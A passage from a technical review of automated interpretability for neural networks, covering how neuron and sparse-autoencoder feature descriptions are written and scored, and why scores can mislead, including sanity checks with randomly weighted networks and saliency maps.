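To compare these methods with the usual one, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions of features and neurons in four language models on both inputs and outputs. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit according to its description and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers amplified the unit while the model continued prompts such as "I think". Using the description, a language model judge then tried to pick out the resulting texts from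 two other sets made by amplifying random units. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Descriptions from top passages beat output-based descriptions on the input test but lost to them on the output test, by up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests. EleutherAI had earlier found no clear benefit from also giving its explainer the tokens a unit promotes, but it scored descriptions only against inputs and suspected that its explainer was too weak to use the extra information.

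The researchers also examined by hand 100 features for which both kinds of description had passed the tests. In 41% of cases, the two descriptions were similar. In 23%, they covered different but compatible aspects of the feature. One such feature fired on references to political events and promoted words for days, weeks and months. In another 23%, the output-based description was a more general version of the input-based one, and in the remaining 13% the two had no clear relation. So even when both descriptions pass the tests, a feature's label often depends on whether someone looked at its inputs or its outputs.

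Output-based descriptions can also help researchers find text that activates a feature when their corpus contains none. Researchers call a feature "dead" if it never fires on their corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 supposedly dead features and wrote prompts based on the tokens that these features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the model's main stream of activations, but only 9% of those from its MLP layers, the blocks that contain its neurons. Most of the features that activated needed just one suitable token after the start-of-text marker.

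An output-based label comes closer than a passage-based one to describing how a unit is used, because it concerns the unit's effect on the output. But it can describe only effects that show up as words. For example, no obvious set of words corresponds to a feature that tracks a token's position in the text. The VocabProj descriptions were also worse for early layers, whose results pass through many steps before they reach the output.

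### Causes far from the firing word

Describing a unit by its top passages or by the tokens it promotes has a limitation that *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls "locality bias". Both methods treat what a unit represents at the token where it fires as enough to describe it, but the cause of the activation may lie much earlier in the text, and its effect may come much later.

One study measured how much of a neuron's activation came from the eight tokens before it, using 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the 20 passages on which each neuron fired most strongly. Those tokens explained the firing well only in the first three layers, and explained less and less of it in later layers. Someone who looks at the words around a highlighted token in a late layer may therefore find a pattern that had little to do with the firing.

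The effects were also often distant, especially those of neurons in early layers. For more than half of the predicted tokens, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the prediction had fired at an earlier position in the text.

Arora and colleagues replace the list of passages with a two-part "attribution profile". The first part applies input times gradient to the neuron's activation instead of the model's output, which gives each earlier token a score for its contribution to the firing. The second part uses the same method to estimate how much the neuron contributes to each possible next token. Explainers then put the two parts into words separately. In a passage about a city, for example, the profile could show that a neuron firing on a comma depends on the city's name 40 words earlier. But the profile is a kind of attribution map, so it can misrepresent the network in the same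 ways as a heatmap.

### Agents that test their own labels

After reading 20 passages, a person who wanted to understand a unit would think of a counterexample and try it. Researchers now build agents (language models with access to tools) that work this way. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes an early one, MAIA, which studies units in image models. MAIA can retrieve the images that activate a unit most, generate new ones from a text prompt, and edit existing ones. If a unit fires on pictures of dogs on grass, MAIA can remove the dog, check whether the unit still fires, and record the result before planning the next experiment.

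*Automating interpretability with agents* describes a similar process for features in language models. The agent collects the passages that activate a feature most strongly, passages from other activation levels, and the tokens the feature promotes, then forms a hypothesis. It writes examples that should activate the feature and examples that should not, amplifies the feature to check its effect on the output, scores its description and revises it. This addresses most of the gaps in the older procedure, but it costs $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. Even at the lower price, describing 1.5 million features would cost about $585,000.

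Much of this work has returned to neurons. Researchers had largely turned to sparse autoencoders because each neuron seemed to respond to too many different things to label, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found autoencoder features much more interpretable than neurons. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that a model's computation can be described with about as few neurons as autoencoder features. Describing neurons also has the advantage of describing the model itself rather than a second network trained to imitate its activations.

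Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used research agents at the company Goodfire to describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model. They looked first at a neuron's role in the network, and only second at how similar the passages that activate it are. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later parts of the network use its output, then grouped its activations into "modes" by these connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one dominant mode. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

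The agents develop their descriptions through experiments, and the results are specific enough to be useful. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, and a language model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues also found that the model's predictions depend mostly on the strongest activations. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the network they studied, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If this is true of other models, labels based on strong activations miss less of what affects predictions than the earlier criticisms suggest.

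Cammarata, who also works at Goodfire, estimates from preliminary checks of another Qwen model that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as "one job". Some apparent exceptions came from the labelling tool, which used only the preceding text. Without the text that followed, it labelled the Titanic neuron with several unrelated jobs, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next.

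A neuron that fires in unrelated contexts can seem much simpler when we look at what it outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, describe a neuron that adds the token "John" in two unrelated cases, for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. "John" is therefore a better label for this neuron, but it names a word the neuron adds and doesn't show that the model connects the Gospel author with the software.

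In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons for a task, using each neuron's top-activating passages, its automated description and a readout of what it adds to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Amplifying chosen neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The combined evidence was good enough to find useful neurons, but these results don't show how much the written descriptions contributed.

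Critics have questioned how far the Goodfire results extend. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that the field set out to explain and predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where a neuron that looks simple on one collection of text may look different. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the 2.9% figure comes from one model. inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same limit. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if every neuron had an accurate name, a person could not read that many to understand how a model chose a single token.

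## What does a high score for a description prove?

People cannot check millions of descriptions by hand, so researchers use language models to score them. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), these scores were a large part of the reason the field moved from studying neurons to studying learned dictionaries. Most scores measure how well a description predicts when a unit fires, but certain wrong descriptions can still do well on each kind of score.

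### Simulation

OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in its 2023 study of GPT-2. A language model reads the description and a passage, without the true activations, and predicts the unit's activation on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the true values:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

Here aᵢ is the true activation on token i, sᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

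A feature that fires on "stop" only right after "don't" or "won't" might be described as "the word 'stop'". On the tokens "please / don't / stop / now", the true activations might be 0, 0, 8, 0 and the activations predicted from the description 0, 0, 10, 0, which gives a correlation of 1. On "don't / stop / at / this / stop", the true activations are 0, 8, 0, 0, 0 but the predictions are 0, 10, 0, 0, 10, and the correlation falls to 0.61. The description is equally wrong in both cases, but the error lowers the score only if the test text contains a "stop" that doesn't follow "don't" or "won't".

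Most of the descriptions in OpenAI's study scored poorly. Scores rose when the researchers used a more capable model to write the descriptions, or had GPT-4 think of counterexamples and revise its description. They took a score of 0.8 to mean that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is narrower than its behaviour in general. The paper's list of contributions credits Leo Gao with first noticing that the explanations were too broad.

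### Detection and fuzzing

Each feature in a sparse autoencoder is inactive on nearly all text, so predicting whether it fires matters more than predicting how strongly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* therefore uses detection scoring, in which a language model reads a feature's description and predicts which passages activate the feature. For each feature, the main experiments used 100 passages that activated it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not.

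Fuzzing applies the same idea to tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature. A description that names the right tokens but omits the context in which they activate the feature can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. For example, the description "the word 'stop'" is enough for the scorer to find the right token in "please don't stop now", but not to exclude a passage about a bus stop.

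Both methods are much cheaper than simulation. With the open model Llama 70B as the scorer, detection cost about $588 per 100,000 features, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation, depending on the version. The researchers also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions matched particular passages. Fuzzing scores correlated best with these ratings (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

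Agreement with people is only modest evidence that a score is sound, because people can also overlook a missing condition. In EleutherAI's earlier experiments, the scorer could hardly ever recognise incorrectly marked passages, possibly because the task was too hard for it. When the researchers asked a model to write passages that fit a description, for many descriptions none of the passages activated the feature.

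A detection score also depends on the test having a far higher share of activating passages than ordinary text. *Sparse Transformer* tests each neuron's description on ten active and ten silent passages, and reports an average accuracy of 0.866 for its main model. Suppose the scorer is equally accurate on both kinds of passage, and the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000. Among 100,000 passages, the scorer would flag about 87 of the 100 active ones, but also about 13,400 silent ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged passages would activate the neuron. The score is still useful for comparing two models on the same test, but it doesn't mean that the description reliably predicts when a neuron fires.

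### The pet neuron

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use a small example to show how scores can favour descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. The example has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires only on the first three, so the right description is "pet".

They compare three scores. Recall is the share of neuron-activating pictures that fit the description. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the description that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one.

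"Dog" fits two pictures, and both activate the neuron, so its precision is 2/2. Its recall is 2/3 because it misses the cat, which also activates the neuron. Three pictures show a dog or activate the neuron, and two do both, so its IoU is 2/3. "Animal" fits all six pictures, including the three that activate the neuron, so its recall is 3/3, and its precision and IoU are both 3/6.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
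|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU ranks "pet" above every other description. Precision gives "dog" and "cat" the same perfect score as "pet", and recall gives "animal" the same score as "pet".

A common way to evaluate a description of a neuron is to show people the pictures that activate the neuron most and ask whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall. Suppose those pictures show two dogs and a cat. People will agree that "pet" fits them, but also that "animal" does. Pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo that don't activate the neuron would count against "animal", but the people judging the description never see them.

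### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests for scores. They start with a description that fits a neuron well and a list of the inputs it applies to. In the missing-labels test, they randomly remove about half of the inputs, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they add random inputs until the list is about twice as long, which imitates a description that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases.

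They applied the tests to 18 scores, using neurons from image and language models and simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in every test. The table shows how ten of the scores did on real neurons.

| Score | Fell after removing labels | Fell after adding labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% | Yes |
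| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | No |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | No |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | No |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes both across all thresholds. Cosine similarity measures how closely the activations and the labels, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases. AUC is the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one.

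The failures mostly occur with neurons that fire rarely. If ten of 10,000 inputs activate a neuron, and a description fits those ten and ten others, half of the description's positive predictions are wrong, so its precision and IoU are both 0.5. But its ordinary accuracy is 99.9%, because it is right about 9,980 silent inputs, and its balanced accuracy is 99.95%. Detection scores usually take the form of accuracy on balanced samples or AUC, so they can also be high for descriptions that are too broad.

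A good score must pass both tests, but passing them is not enough. Cosine similarity passes, for example, but it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. Oikarinen and colleagues separately compared scores on neurons with known functions, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, by checking whether each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.

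### Top and random passages

Pearson correlation passes the label tests when the inputs are a fair sample. OpenAI's simulation score also uses Pearson correlation, but OpenAI calculated it for each neuron on five passages containing the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. This saves money, since a small random sample would rarely include any passage on which the neuron is active. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a similar mixture of 25 top-activating inputs and 25 random ones. On this mixture, correlation failed the extra-labels test, and its result on neurons with known functions fell from 0.88 to 0.66.

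Neither half of the sample is likely to show that a description is too broad. The top passages all activate the neuron, and a broad description fits them. The random passages could contain counterexamples, but most concepts are rare in random text.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give an example. A neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "year 2000 and 2001". If a share p of passages contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random passages does is

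1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If "2001" occurs in one passage in 10,000, this chance is about 0.05%, so the description will almost always get a perfect score even though it is wrong about one of the two years it names.

Collecting a fair sample for human raters is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) reduces the cost with importance sampling, which selects informative inputs more often and corrects for this in the calculation. Even so, its crowdsourced study used 180 inputs and three raters per neuron, and cost about $2.20 per description. The expected error in the estimated correlation was still 20% to 25%.

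### What the best descriptions got wrong

Huang and colleagues also checked 300 of OpenAI's descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. To find false alarms, they used GPT-3.5 to list words that fitted a description and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron fired. To find omissions, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether that text fitted the description.

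Average precision was 0.64, so on average a neuron did not fire on 36% of the examples that fitted its description. Average recall was 0.50, so the description missed half of the examples on which the neuron did fire. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0 for random pairings of neurons and descriptions. The descriptions therefore contained information about the neurons, but even the best ones did not reliably predict when a neuron would fire.

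One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, described as responding to colour words, fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

The original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it did not help to distinguish the better descriptions from the worse ones. All 300 descriptions scored between 0.8 and 1, which left little room for a strong correlation, but within that range a score of 0.9 was no more reassuring than 0.8.

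Some errors are hard to define because the descriptions are vague. More than 30% of the descriptions in OpenAI's collection contain the words "related to". It is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta, or only the ingredients of pizza. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" could include or exclude question marks. A person or model has to interpret such a description before scoring it, and different interpretations can give different scores. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better than natural language for explanations that people use to make technical decisions.

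### Whether a score is repeatable

A score that describes a feature should stay about the same when researchers repeat the test with other passages. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, checked this for sparse autoencoder features from two language models. They scored the same features while changing the corpus, the random selection of passages, the explainer model or the wording of the description. To measure consistency they used the intraclass correlation coefficient:

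ICC = σ²(between features) / [σ²(between features) + σ²(within features)]

The numerator measures how much features really differ, and the second term in the denominator measures how much a single feature's score changes between repetitions. A ratio near 1 means the scores mostly reflect stable differences between features. The researchers regard ratios below 0.5 as poor.

With new passages from the same corpus, the coefficient for simulation was slightly below zero in both models. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another no more than expected by chance. Detection was the most stable score overall, but its coefficients under new draws were only 0.18 and 0.07.

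Average scores changed much less, so a researcher who looked only at averages would not notice the problem. Average detection scores for the smaller model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. Rewording a description also made little difference to simulation and detection scores, which suggests that both scores depend on its meaning. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even under rewording, with coefficients of 0.24 and 0.27, although they had agreed best with human ratings in the earlier comparison.

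Some of this variation may be legitimate, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia and on GitHub. A coefficient can also be low because the features in a sample are about equally easy to describe, so there are few real differences to detect. But neither explanation makes a single high score more informative about the feature that received it. Comparisons between types of autoencoder are also uncertain, because testing choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did.

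### Goodfire's evaluations

In the Goodfire study of neurons in a Qwen model, Tigges and colleagues avoid relying on one score by using four evaluations: detection, mode classification, simulation and input synthesis. Mode classification concerns the groups into which they sort a neuron's activations.

The 95% detection accuracy was measured against random text. This is strong evidence that the descriptions capture something specific about the passages that activate a neuron, but weaker evidence that they identify exactly which passages do so. For example, random text seldom mentions any American state, so "western American states" might score nearly as well as "Colorado" for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. A harder test would replace the random text with passages about Utah and Wyoming.

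In input synthesis, text written from the description activated the neuron more strongly than anything in the corpus, so the description must identify at least one thing that activates the neuron strongly. It may still omit others. If the pet neuron's description left out cats, for example, text about dogs would still activate the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues found that evaluations that generate new inputs are biased towards such narrow descriptions. The input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues has the same bias because it also relies on sentences written to fit the description.

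Unlike Pearson correlation, Goodfire's version of simulation weights mistakes in the simulated activations by how much they affect the language model's predictions. The researchers removed a neuron, which made the predictions worse, then used its description to simulate its activations token by token and measured how much of the damage the simulated values repaired. They repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. For example, if removing a neuron raised the prediction error by 0.010 and the best possible repair lowered it by 0.008, 73% would mean a reduction of about 0.006.

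This result applies only to strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues define as positive activations above the 97th percentile and negative ones below the 3rd. They find that they can describe stronger activations more precisely.

The study also includes baselines with random directions in place of neurons. These baselines matter because annotators in the BERT study found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

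The 73% shows that a description can supply values good enough for the rest of the network to use. But the network's own connections determine what happens to those values, so a description that states exactly when the neuron fires could do perfectly well on this test even if it omits or misstates what the model does with the neuron's output.

### Whether the model uses the feature

OpenAI researchers acknowledged this gap in 2023. They gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which could either signal that the next word should start with a capital letter or add one to a count of sentences. "Fires on full stops" would get a perfect score in either case, because scores based on inputs cannot distinguish two functions with the same trigger. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds "John" to the output, and its description could be accurate about when the neuron fires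 but leave out this effect.

Selecting descriptions with better input scores doesn't solve the problem. For neurons in a Llama model, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions that another group had chosen from several candidates by simulation score. These passed the input test 89.8% of the time, compared with 85.6% for descriptions written from top passages without this selection. But output-based descriptions did better than them on the output test.

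*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* proposes a score for the effects themselves. The researchers generate text with and without an intervention on the feature, then measure how much more likely the description becomes to a language model that has read the altered text:

S = average of [log p(z | altered text) − log p(z | normal text)]

Here z is the description and p is the probability that the scoring model gives it. If the description has a probability of 1 in 10,000 after normal text and 1 in 100 after altered text, the gain is log 100, or about 4.6 with natural logarithms. The researchers compare interventions of equal strength because a very strong one could make the model repeat a single word, which would be easy to describe.

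Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One feature promotes words to do with reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs, and its detection score is only 0.6. A feature with a low input score may therefore still have a function that can be described by its effect on the model's output.

Even a high intervention score does not fully establish how the model uses a feature, because it measures what the feature can do when researchers set its strength rather than what it does when the model is working normally. Huang and colleagues came closer to testing use by swapping activations between two ordinary inputs. In their example, if some neurons carry the year, then running the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with those neurons' activations from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001.

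They applied this test to OpenAI's descriptions for numbers, verbs, times and places, with tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. For each task, they swapped a growing share of the neurons, starting with those whose descriptions had the highest scores for the concept. On most tasks, this changed the answers about as often as swapping randomly chosen neurons. Choosing neurons by their descriptions worked better than chance for numbers, but much worse than choosing them by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words.

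Despite this result, the descriptions may still have been right about what activates the neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, so the information was probably spread across many neurons. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the relevant words accounted for about 80% of the effect, but that 20% is still hundreds of neurons. On most of these tasks, though, using the high-scoring descriptions to choose which neurons to edit would have worked about as well as choosing at random.

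## Would an untrained network yield an equally good explanation?

A description can predict a unit's activations well even if training had nothing to do with the pattern it describes. To check for this, researchers repeat the analysis on an untrained network, usually a copy with random weights. If both networks yield equally good explanations, the explanation of the trained network isn't evidence of anything it learned. The explanation may still be true, because the pattern could come from the input or the network's layout, which both networks share, but the pattern could also be a product of the method.

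The best-known control of this kind comes from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts, an analysis that was standard at the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations. Because the salmon was dead, the fault had to lie in the analysis. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of places they tested. With a threshold of 5%, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 false positives.

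### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied the same idea to heatmaps. They took Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and replaced its trained weights with random numbers in 17 steps, working back from the output towards the input. After each step they made a new heatmap of the same picture and compared it with the trained network's heatmap. A method that explains what the network has learned should produce a very different map once that learning is gone.

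Randomizing the weights changed the maps of the plain gradient and of GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last layer that still keeps track of position. But Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it works backwards through the network, produced nearly the same map when every weight was random. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM. An engineer using either of these two methods to find out why a network makes mistakes would get much the same map from an untrained network.

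Input times gradient gave mixed results, as did integrated gradients, a related method that averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. In a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after several steps, although the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost at once. The outline can survive because a pixel with the value 0 always scores 0, whatever the gradient. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 9 and 8. If the trained network's gradients are 2, −1, 1 and −2, the scores are 0, 0, 9 and −16. If random weights give gradients of −1, 3, −2 and 1, the scores are 0, 0, −18 and 8. Both non-zero scores have changed sign, but the same two pixels stand out in both maps. Many heatmaps display only the size of a score, which hides the change of sign.

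In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that the labels had no real connection to the pictures. They trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new pictures, these networks did no better than chance. But for a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and input times gradient showed its shape. The researchers compare this to randomly reassigning the diagnoses in a set of CT scans. If the explanation of a scan stayed the same afterwards, it could not have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

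They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Its output closely resembled some of the heatmaps. Edges tend to outline the main object in a photograph, so a viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird will easily take an outline of the bird as confirmation.

### Disputes about the heatmap test

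A heatmap method can fail this test for reasons other than ignoring the weights. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. Correct maps for a trained network and a random one might therefore both highlight the digit and look alike, even if the method responded fully to the weights.

They designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on something that an untrained one would not single out. In one task, each input paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the right answer was always the object from a fixed group of five that included espresso. After training, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso and not the baboon, whereas for a random network the maps covered both. Guided Backpropagation can therefore reflect what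 a network has learned, at least when the task is designed to reveal it.

This rebuts the general criticism of the method, but it does little to support the individual maps in the original experiment. If a random network produces the same outline of a junco, the outline isn't evidence that the trained network learned to find juncos, even if both maps are correct.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test also rewards noise. One of its measures of similarity between maps A and B is the structural similarity index. Without its small constants and its term for average brightness, the index for a patch of the picture is

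2σ_AB / (σ_A² + σ_B²)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, which measures how much they vary together, and σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances. Identical maps score 1. Two maps of unrelated random noise score about 0, which counts as a perfect result, although neither contains any information about the network. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, so noise may explain part of the plain gradient's success.

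Randomising from the output backwards also leaves much of the network intact at first. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output whatever the weights above them, so a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to remain influential. If one group of units has activations at least ten times as large as those in another group of the same size, and its total contribution to a unit with random weights is positive, Binder and colleagues' formula implies that the weaker group's contribution is larger at most about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged. In one such network, the outputs before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated, so a faithful map had to stay partly the same.

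Binder and colleagues then compared the methods by blurring the highest-scoring patches of each picture and measuring how much the network's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients, reversing much of the earlier ranking. This test is imperfect too, because blurred pictures are unnatural inputs. The researchers agree that changing the model's weights should change the explanation, but they would use the randomised control only as a yes-or-no test, not to rank the methods that pass it.

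Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. To reduce the reward for noise, they averaged each heatmap over 50 slightly altered copies of the picture. Gradient-based methods then looked worse, though the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. They also proposed a version that doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel:

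score = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

Here ξ is the entropy of a map's attribution scores, which measures how evenly they spread over the range of possible values. The metric is positive if randomizing all the weights increases this entropy. None of the ten methods tested was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset, and none produced fully random maps for a fully random network.

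Most of this evidence concerns images. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) reports that the conclusions don't transfer directly to text, but confirms that methods which multiply by the input carry the input's patterns into the map, whatever the model's weights are.

### Features in a network that has learned nothing

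Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same control to features and their written descriptions in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on those of several random versions of each model. One random version was the model before training. The others had random weights with the same average and spread in place of the trained ones, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the vectors that represent each token at the input and output.

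They drew 100 features from each autoencoder. A Llama model with 70 billion weights described the features and scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing, which tests whether a description identifies the tokens that activate a feature. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. The lower scores fit an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues (2023), whose scores separated trained single-layer models from random ones.

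To check whether descriptions would score well on anything, the researchers added a control designed to score poorly. They kept the trained weights but replaced each token's vector with new random noise every time the token occurred. Descriptions for this control scored close to chance, so the scoring does detect some real regularity, which random networks evidently have too.

Much of that regularity probably comes from language itself. Any particular word or topic is absent from most text, so only a few of the many things a text could contain are present at once. Suppose a list of numbers z records which ones are present, and the network's activations are x = Dz, where each column of the matrix D is the direction for one item. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix W gives

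Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so an autoencoder can look for the new directions in the same way. Real layers are more complicated, and in toy experiments, random networks with non-linear layers even seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results.

A description such as "the word 'Wednesday'" may therefore be perfectly accurate for a feature of a random network. To distinguish such features from more abstract ones, the researchers measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens:

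H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation in its top passages that falls on token t. If a feature fires only on "Wednesday", H is 0. If its activation is spread equally over four tokens, H is 2, using base-2 logarithms.

| Version of the largest model | Fuzzing score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Above chance | Rises in later layers |
| Random weights | Similar to the trained model | Lower, without this rise |
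| Trained weights, noise as input vectors | Near chance | High throughout |

Token entropy separates trained from random models where fuzzing does not. But high entropy alone doesn't indicate an abstract concept, since the version with noise as input also has it. To suggest an abstract concept, a feature needs both a wide spread of tokens and a description that predicts them. Even then, it could fire on several tokens because of something superficial, such as a shared spelling. Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary, and they tested only one family of models. They conclude that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have found something learned in a trained model, but they don't rule out that autoencoders do.

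### Tests that favour the trained model

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, compared a one-billion-weight Pythia model before and after training. It scored descriptions by detection instead of fuzzing, and the trained model did only slightly better.

Other tests showed clearer differences. In one, the researchers picked the features that best matched a known concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text, and trained a simple classifier on those features alone. Classifiers that used features from the trained model did significantly better. The trained model's features also did better in a test that began with a deliberately biased classifier, trained on biographies in which, for example, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The researchers switched off the features most closely tied to gender and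 checked whether the classifier became better at recognising the profession, which can happen only if the autoencoder has separate features for gender and profession.

Replacing activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions also preserved predictions better in the trained model than in an untrained one. This result is less informative, because an untrained model's predictions are essentially random and leave little to preserve.

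The untrained model scored higher than the trained one on one test, in which the researchers switched off the features for one category and measured whether only that category's classifier got worse. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, since classifiers for the untrained model start from a lower accuracy and the test measures changes within a model. The same caution applies to the results that favour training. A classifier with access to all the activations, without an autoencoder, reached 94% on the trained model and 84% on the untrained one, so part of the trained model's lead comes from the model and not from the features the autoencoder found.

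Together, the two studies suggest that description scores barely differ between trained and untrained models, while tests based on concepts that people chose in advance usually distinguish the two. Such tests are stronger evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, but they need labelled examples, so they cover very few of the thousands of features in a typical dictionary. For the rest, a researcher usually has only the description and its score.

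### Reading a concept from random activations

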